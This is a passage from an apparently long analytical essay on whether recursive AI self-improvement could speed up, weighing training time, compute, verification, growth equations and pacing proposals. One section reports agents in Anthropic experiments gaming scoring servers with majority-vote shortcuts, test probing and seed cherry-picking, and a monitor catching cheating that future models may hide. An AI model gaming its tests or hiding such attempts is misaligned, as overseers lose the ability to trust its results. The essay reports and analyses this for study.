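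These gains help most if a company uses them to run more experiments on models of the same size. If it builds bigger models instead, its experiments have to grow too, so it can't run more full-size ones than before. Gains can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose two parts each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to zero. The total falls by half and can't fall further until AI also improves the other part. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

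### Improving a model without starting again

An AI can avoid long training runs by improving an existing model. Better harnesses and prompts require no retraining, and further training of a finished model usually needs much less compute than training one from scratch. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of these kinds often matched the benefit of a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally that of a hundredfold increase, though only in particular areas.

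OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI assumes that this training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model, presumably GPT-4o. If training the underlying model had taken 90 days, the same chips could have done the extra training in one to 27 days, or somewhat longer because this type of training uses chips less efficiently.

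So a company does not have to wait three months for every important improvement. This is probably the best reply to the objection about training time, and it makes it realistic for a round of improvement to take days or weeks. Changes to the harness can take only minutes, but their gains run out. To keep compressing years into hours, an AI would have to keep finding large improvements that need hardly any training or experiments.

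### Shorter training runs

Forethought treats training time and limited compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes AI progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. It argues that both would slow progress but would not necessarily stop it from accelerating, because more efficient methods could make each training run and experiment shorter than the last.

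If the first run takes 90 days, each later run takes half as long as the one before, and all other work takes no time, the runs last 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on. Together they take less than 180 days, however many there are. The twelfth run takes about an hour.

Months-long training runs at the start therefore prevent an immediate jump to very fast progress, but still allow it later. The eleven runs before the hour-long one take nearly six months in total. At Forethought's rate of one doubling in efficiency every six months, shortening the run that much would normally take five and a half years, so doing it in six months is a speed-up of about 11. Forethought likewise expects a software intelligence explosion to produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

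The calculation also leaves out a trade-off. A company can use an efficiency gain to train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time. If it uses every gain to shorten the run, the AI doing the research never improves. To halve the length of a run while doubling the effective amount of training, the company has to make training four times as efficient each time. Chan and colleagues mention more efficient training and repeated improvement of the same model as possible ways around long runs, but say it is unclear how far either can go. They found no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit progress.

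### Software and hardware

More chips would relieve most of these limits, and AI can help design them. But a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has the power to run them. Hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Chan and colleagues contrast this with software, where a company can put an improved AI to work on the next improvement almost at once.

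Over months and years, the two kinds of improvement reinforce each other. Better AI earns a company more money, which it spends on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress, though they expect it to be slower than the software loop. They cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in research compute accounts for much of the company's recent speed-up.

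The stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which is about 0.14% in ten hours, so an AI that compressed a year of development into ten hours would have to rely almost entirely on the chips it had at the start.

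## Limits set by testing and review

Even with all the chips it could use, an AI would still have to check whether each change to itself was an improvement. The fifth premise is that these checks are too quick to slow development down. Whether that is true depends on the kind of check. The table lists the kinds from fastest to slowest, with rough times for checking one change.

| Check | Usual time | Reliability |
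|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Seconds to minutes | High for the behaviour they cover, none for the rest |
| Timing | Seconds to minutes | High, provided the output is still correct |
| Benchmark | Minutes to days | Moderate, because agents can game it and skill may not carry over |
| Human review | Minutes to days | Moderate, because reviewers miss bugs |
| Trial on real work | Days to months | High, if somebody can tell good results from bad |
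| Mathematical proof | Minutes to years, or never | Highest, but only for exactly what it proves |

Fast checks work best on the changes that matter least to the case for rapid self-improvement. An automatic test can show within a minute that a rewritten kernel still multiplies correctly, but no one has a test that fast for whether a new model is better at AI research. An AI also can't replace testing with more reasoning. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) cites evidence that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback.

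### The Gödel machine

A proof that a change will help would make trials unnecessary. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains how such a machine would find these proofs and act on them.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to either piece. It reasons from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, a formula that scores how well things go over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs. The machine switches to a rewrite once the searcher has proved that switching now gives higher expected utility than keeping the present software.

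If the machine keeps its current code, it will go on searching, so the proof must also show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for whatever the search might find later. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores better by the old one. This makes the design safe in principle, because a bad change can't get through by luck or by gaming a test. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms. If the utility function leaves out something that people care about, the machine could prove a change beneficial and still do harm.

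In practice the machine would hardly ever change anything. Its first searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and a program's share of the running time shrinks steeply with its length. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the right program is 30 instructions long, that program gets one part in 10^30 of the running time. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 32,000 years to run its first step. Schmidhuber describes ways to reuse earlier proofs, and the searcher can speed itself up, but neither helps until the searcher has found a first proof.

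Searching for proofs is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2003, since AI agents can now write proofs as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lack of suitable axioms is a bigger obstacle. Mathematicians agree on the axioms for whole numbers, but nobody has axioms from which to prove that a new training method will make a language model better at research, so developers find out by training the model. Even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power, the machine would have to pass over some good changes because, as Kurt Gödel showed, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

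Schmidhuber gives an example of an easy proof. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of installing it or of keeping the current code.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem implies that an AI can't have a universal checker that sorts all possible rewrites into good and bad, though it doesn't rule out the AI verifying some of its improvements. The theorem concerns what programs compute, for example whether a program ever gives a wrong answer. No general procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

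Rice's theorem is a poor objection to rapid self-improvement. It doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. For example, if a program reads a whole number and prints its double, one line of algebra proves that it never prints an odd number. An AI also chooses which programs to write, so it can use a checker that answers "correct", "wrong" or "don't know" and keep only the rewrites it proves correct. This loses some good rewrites but lets no bad ones through. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number.

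### Evidence in place of proof

Working systems rely on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its benchmark, and tests let some mistakes through. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a system that tests 100 such changes will accept about five.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit such mistakes. The system generates changes in one stage and confirms them in another. The user sets a limit on the chance that the system will ever accept a change that doesn't help, and the system divides this limit among the changes it tests. With a 5% limit, it could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The drawback is that later changes need stronger and stronger evidence, so the system must either do more testing or reject more real improvements.

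Small improvements take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, and its developers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement with a test that passes useless changes 5% of the time. To detect a rise to 60%, the old and new versions would each have to attempt about 300 randomly chosen tasks. To detect a rise to 51%, they would need about 31,000 each. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, but detecting a gain one-tenth as large still takes roughly a hundred times as many attempts. The attempts can run side by side, so the extra testing mainly requires more chips. If an AI's improvements get smaller from round to round, it needs more and more chips to tell whether they are improvements.

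*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a further problem for an agent that can redesign itself freely. If the agent can choose from enough possible versions of itself, some will do well on any fixed set of test questions by chance. A better score is then not enough evidence of improvement, unless the range of versions the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of test data.

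### Why ability is harder to check than speed

Developers can check a speed-up by comparing the new program's answers with the old program's, but some speed-ups are still false. The new program may leave out part of its job or have stored the answers to the test inputs. The clock may stop before the chip has finished, or the new version may have run when the computer was less busy. Developers can catch most of these cases by using new inputs, repeating the measurement and keeping the timing code where the agent can't edit it, which usually adds only minutes.

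An old model can't supply the right answers to problems that only the new one can solve. Developers therefore test new models on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. As *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out, a better benchmark score does not show that a model has improved at other kinds of task. Where no automatic check exists, someone has to judge the results, and AI can't yet fully replace people in that role. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

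Skill at long tasks takes a long time to measure. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so an AI ten times as fast as a person would need 17 hours per attempt. Running many attempts at once would make the result more reliable but would not produce it sooner. If an AI were supposed to do a year of development in an hour, even one such test would take too long. People also need time to build suitable tests. According to Anthropic, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the model handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR's collection of tasks could not measure beyond that length.

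A faster AI would also get through its own tests faster. If it worked 2,000 times as fast as a person, it would finish the month-long task in five minutes. This is a good reply for work that is only thinking and writing code, but a weaker one for AI research, where a month's work often includes experiments or a training run.

### When agents game the test

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. The agents got their scores back quickly, which would also help a self-improving AI. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the design. The models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. A strong model with 4 billion weights learned to do this from the often mistaken judgements of a weak model with half a billion. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong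 model would reach 80% after training on correct judgements, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap.

The researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, at a cost of about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours. The copies could submit results as often as they liked to a server that held the right answers and returned a score.

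The gains only partly carried over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Another method closed 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea at that size and suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too crude, so this is weak evidence that such methods can't work on full-size models. Still, the method's high score on small models did not predict this result, so an AI that relied on that quick score alone could have built the method into its successor and gained nothing.

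Some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one always choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which were correct. Others worked out which model had written each program, because some models were right more often. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove such shortcuts beforehand. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

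Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It recommends tests that agents can't tamper with and human inspection of results and methods. Such inspection would limit automated research to the pace of the inspectors. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback, or a gap between the test and the real goal, can steer self-improvement in the wrong direction. A version that wins by gaming the test then designs the next version.

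A later experiment had better results. Anthropic asked Claude to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked with. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and in 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%.

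A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, but it would have missed any it did not recognise. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The experiment shows that gains from automated research can carry over to a full-size model when the agents work on that model directly. It took two and a half days and more than 50 attempted solutions.

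### The cost of checking

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens self-improving agents use for checking. The "tax" in recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than do its tasks. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each worked through 105 coding tasks from seven software projects and 89 command-line tasks. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents could change only their notes, skills or harness. The study compared six set-ups, including one in which the agent never changed. It scored each task before the agent could learn from the result, so an agent gained nothing by repeating old tasks successfully.

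Three of the methods checked new versions by rerunning them on tasks the agent had already completed. This verification used 74.8% of the self-improvement tokens in Meta-Harness, 78.1% in EvoSkill and 93.6% in RRSI. When the tokens used for the tasks themselves are included, verification made up between 48% and 61% of the total. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek's model, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its older versions and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

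A much simpler method involved no retesting. After every four tasks, the model reviewed its failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it read before each new task. This matched or beat the three more complex methods in all four combinations of model and task set, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Some of the margins were tiny, such as on the command-line tasks, where DeepSeek's model solved 70 with the note and 69 with Meta-Harness.

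These results do not show that agents can do without checks. The checks that used the most tokens were weak, because Meta-Harness and EvoSkill compared versions on only the last two or four tasks, where a better version could easily score worse by chance. The agent that kept a note still learned from the benchmark which tasks it had failed, and an agent doing new work may not have that information. Token counts also don't measure how long checking takes, because many tests can run at once. The results show that checking can use more tokens than the work itself, but leave open how much it would delay an AI with plenty of chips.

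### Human review

At many software companies, a second programmer reviews each change before it joins the main code. The reviewer looks for mistakes that the tests miss and considers whether the change is a good idea. If a change takes eight hours to write and one hour to review, an AI that writes it instantly makes the whole process nine times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this is the largest speedup that faster writing alone can achieve.

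The amount of code also makes review difficult. At the peak of the Bun project, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reviewer gets through ten lines a minute, keeping up would take 130 reviewers. A company without that many can let changes queue, read them less carefully or have an AI review them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

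At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer already checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change goes in. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result, because Anthropic's own engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Three independent reviewers of this quality would catch about 70%, though three copies of one model may well miss the same bugs. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which somebody has to check.

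Review has not stopped AI development from speeding up so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is a strong reason to doubt that review will soon halt the acceleration, but a much weaker reason to think that review could keep up with development thousands of times faster than today's.

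### Deliberate waits

A company can also choose to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors.

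If each new model needs the previous one's help, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Either wait would rule out compressing years of development into hours by training successors. But the rule applies only to newly trained models, so it would not stop an AI from rewriting its own harness during the wait.

The expected delay to AI progress is much smaller than these limits might suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays are so short partly because older models can continue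 the research while a new one waits. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and recommends a wait longer than 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude once it takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

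The benefit of a delay also depends on how people use it. Anthropic has separately delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, the delay let the company move staff to security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

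## Whether each round of improvement speeds up the next

Each round of self-improvement makes the AI better at the next round but uses up the easiest improvements. The sixth premise is that the gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty for enough rounds to matter.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe a process that feeds on itself with one equation:

rate of progress = k × A^r

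A is the level of the technology, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the exponent that determines whether progress speeds up. In most work on AI, A stands for efficiency, meaning how much research the AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling is also twice as large a step, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

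| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When r is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. With r at 2, this happens 24 months after the start, and the fifteenth doubling takes about half an hour.

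Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. The equation can still describe part of the AI's growth well, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. If r stayed above 1 for long enough, progress that once took years could take hours.

### Where r comes from

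Ord derives r from a standard equation for research done by people:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

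When AI does all the research, L grows along with A. The amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, r is therefore 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so the extra labour must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 makes r equal to 1.2, and a β of 0.8 makes it 0.8. Good's intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research can slow down even when it is fully automated.

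Because A stands for efficiency, this derivation describes AI researchers who grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls that a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its intelligence. But intelligence has no agreed scale, and the value of r depends on which scale is used. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a program whose odds of beating a fixed opponent double every year gains the same number of rating points every year. For the same program, r is 1 if A stands for the odds and 0 if A stands for the rating.

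### Estimates of the return on research

Researchers can't estimate λ and β separately from the data, so they estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This ratio equals λ/β in Ord's equation, so it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, though the two numbers otherwise differ.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin with Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition software and adjust it five times:

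| Step | Doubling ratio |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design methods for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

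They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible and put about 60% on progress accelerating once AI has taken over.

The adjustments matter more than the original data. The ratio doubles in the second row because Davidson and Houlden compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 alone, the final ratio would be about 1.0, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

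Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from image recognition and 1.89 from language models, all with wide ranges. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to triple each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. But they cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when gains from work done after the main training run are included. That would raise the ratio to 2.1.

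As Ord explains, even accurate measurements of returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually explode, because returns may rise or fall later. If A's monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points each month, A would remain finite on every future date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a run towards infinity.

### Forethought's forecast

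In a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden use their estimates to simulate a software intelligence explosion. They start with an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody pauses the work to understand it or make it safe. In the simulation, handing research to this AI makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, the doubling ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the ratio falls to zero as software approaches its limits.

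Each run of the simulation draws its parameters at random from the plausible ranges. The results measure progress in years at the recent rate, which includes the growth in chips:

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times, but won't reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. When they simulate a gradual handover to AI, which requires more favourable starting values, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to about 30%.

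Ten years in four months is a speed-up factor of 30, and fitting a year into an hour would require progress nearly 300 times as fast as that. The gap is even wider when every parameter is at its median. In that case, the doubling time for software falls from three months before the handover to about 11 days just after it, then shrinks to about nine days before it starts to lengthen again. Almost all of the speed-up comes from handing over the research rather than from each round speeding up the next.

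A few combinations of parameters do lead to progress on the scale of hours. If every parameter takes its most favourable value, the doubling time starts at about three days and drops below an hour within two weeks. The simulation allows this because it sets no minimum time for a doubling. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the AI has to retrain its successors, and the odds hardly changed. But in that version, training runs get shorter whenever progress gets faster, with no lower limit. The claim about hours depends heavily on whether such a limit exists.

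### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvements arrive in rounds, because an AI can't use a better version of itself until that version exists. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The howl climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, though it seems to rise smoothly. In AI development, a step can last from seconds to decades, depending on which part of the system is changing.

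Ord illustrates why generation time matters with a simplified version of an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes half a year and the fourth a quarter. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

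Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was more cautious. He expected the cost of computing to halve every four years, then every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reached infinity 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years after the AI project could afford its first large investments, depending on how much it spent each year. But he noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. For the middle case, he expected the scientific community to become at least 100 times as large, and he compared the result to getting a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, in one year.

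Ord proves that improvement in rounds can reach infinity by a fixed date exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains make a finite sum. If the gains have a finite total, the AI's total improvement never exceeds it, however many rounds it completes.

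Gains of any size therefore can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the AI's ability never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies it by a huge and rapidly growing number. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, only slightly less, the times add up to about 101 years. The AI's ability then becomes infinite within that time, even if its gains are only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

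The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Yudkowsky describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, shows how much the time between generations matters. In that reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms released late. With the same multiplication factor but without that dependence, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

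Suppose that no round in the simplified Solomonoff example can take less than a week, perhaps because the AI has to run an experiment. The first seven rounds take 104, 52, 26, 13, 6.5, 3.25 and about 1.6 weeks, which adds up to almost four years. Halving the time again would bring it below a week, so every later round takes exactly one week and progress continues at one doubling a week. This is 104 times the original pace, so what used to be a year of progress takes three and a half days. To make that much progress in an hour, the AI would have to complete a round every two hours.

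Larger gains per round could partly make up for a minimum round length. If an AI's ability starts at 1 and each weekly round adds the square of its current level, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and after six weeks to more than ten trillion. A minimum round length keeps ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't limit how much an AI can gain in one round. Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead multiply ability by a fixed amount. Progress would then accelerate while AI took over the work and shortened the rounds. It would later settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off as it approached a limit. Progress could still be dangerously fast, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year.

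### Efficiency and capability

The standard growth equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this implausible result by separating capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

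An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but overall progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips have to cover them all, so no more labour is available.

Tadepalli estimates a doubling ratio for each. The capability ratio is based on METR's time horizons and task lengths. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people were doing half of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20%, and a second would cut it to 8%.

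| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals include values below 1. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on which inputs Tadepalli counted as plausible, and it leaves out the compute that experiments and training runs need, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

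The comparison between the ratios is more reliable. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the combinations, so it is the more likely obstacle. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could therefore settle much of the question by publishing how fast the efficiency of their best models is improving.

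The result also means that even large growth in time horizons is weak evidence for the sixth premise. An AI that can do longer tasks has met one of the two conditions, the one Tadepalli considers easier.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's capability index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. They calculate that the feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

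Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the benefit was close to zero at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be further below the threshold. However, they also think this gain is rising, because newer models help researchers much more than early ones did.

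The threshold is as uncertain as the doubling ratio used to calculate it. If the efficiency of AI software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop was already strong enough for each round to speed up the next. The data are too poor to show which rate is right.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration might be narrow. An AI could keep getting better at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is hard to check. The loop would continue because it depends only on the narrow skill. A company might then see years of progress in the efficiency of its training code in a few months, but much less progress in what its AI can do for anyone else.

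*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for a disease. This number is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The boost counts only if it survives testing and gets into the next system. If the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows with each development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

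Fast progress doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1, since a company can also move fast by hiring people and buying chips. Feedback can also speed up progress when the number is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number stays below 1, but feedback still cuts the time between roughly human-level AI and AI well beyond that level from 72 years to 53. Companies that have no loop on their own can also form one together if each one's improvements help the others enough.

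Burtsev also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in between. Ord reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of equation. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the 72 years shrink to less than six months, a speed-up factor of 160. This scenario is not a forecast, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate the possibilities, but even its speed-up is far below a factor of 8,760.

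### Evolution and diminishing returns

All these estimates come from research by people on AI that was less capable than they were. Yudkowsky's case for a much stronger loop relies instead on human evolution. As he describes it, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Evolution also works by random mutation and selection, whereas an AI could choose its changes deliberately.

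Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in computing power. Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. They invented science and computers, but their neurons are no faster than before. An AI could use each discovery to improve the mind that makes the next one. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help, as all AIs had when he wrote in 2013, or to grow very rapidly, with little room in between.

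However, the fossil record is a weak guide to software. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns, and that what is difficult for evolution is almost certainly not what is difficult for an engineer. Evolution can show that it was not extremely hard to improve somewhat on an ape's brain, but not how hard it is to improve an AI that is already better than its developers.

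The evidence for diminishing returns is more direct. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI research has also used up some easy gains that can be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Gains also tended to shrink over time in the experiments on self-improving agents described earlier.

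This evidence doesn't refute the sixth premise. Efficient AI provides extra research labour, and farming has no equivalent. Past industries show that β is above zero, but the premise requires only that λ be larger than β. The shrinking gains in experiments are also less decisive than they look, because most of the systems tested couldn't change their models' weights.

The historical evidence makes a long acceleration harder to believe. The rapid growth Yudkowsky describes needs high returns to continue through many rounds, and the estimates for AI are close to the border between speeding up and slowing down even for the first few. He also gave a wide range for the period before superintelligence, writing that it might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

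Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI to concentrate on quick improvements is sound. An investment that grows by 0.1% every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the AI can keep reinvesting the gains, which is far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. An AI would therefore improve its code before it built chip factories. But he accepts that the gains from changing the code will eventually reach a limit.

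### Where software runs out of room

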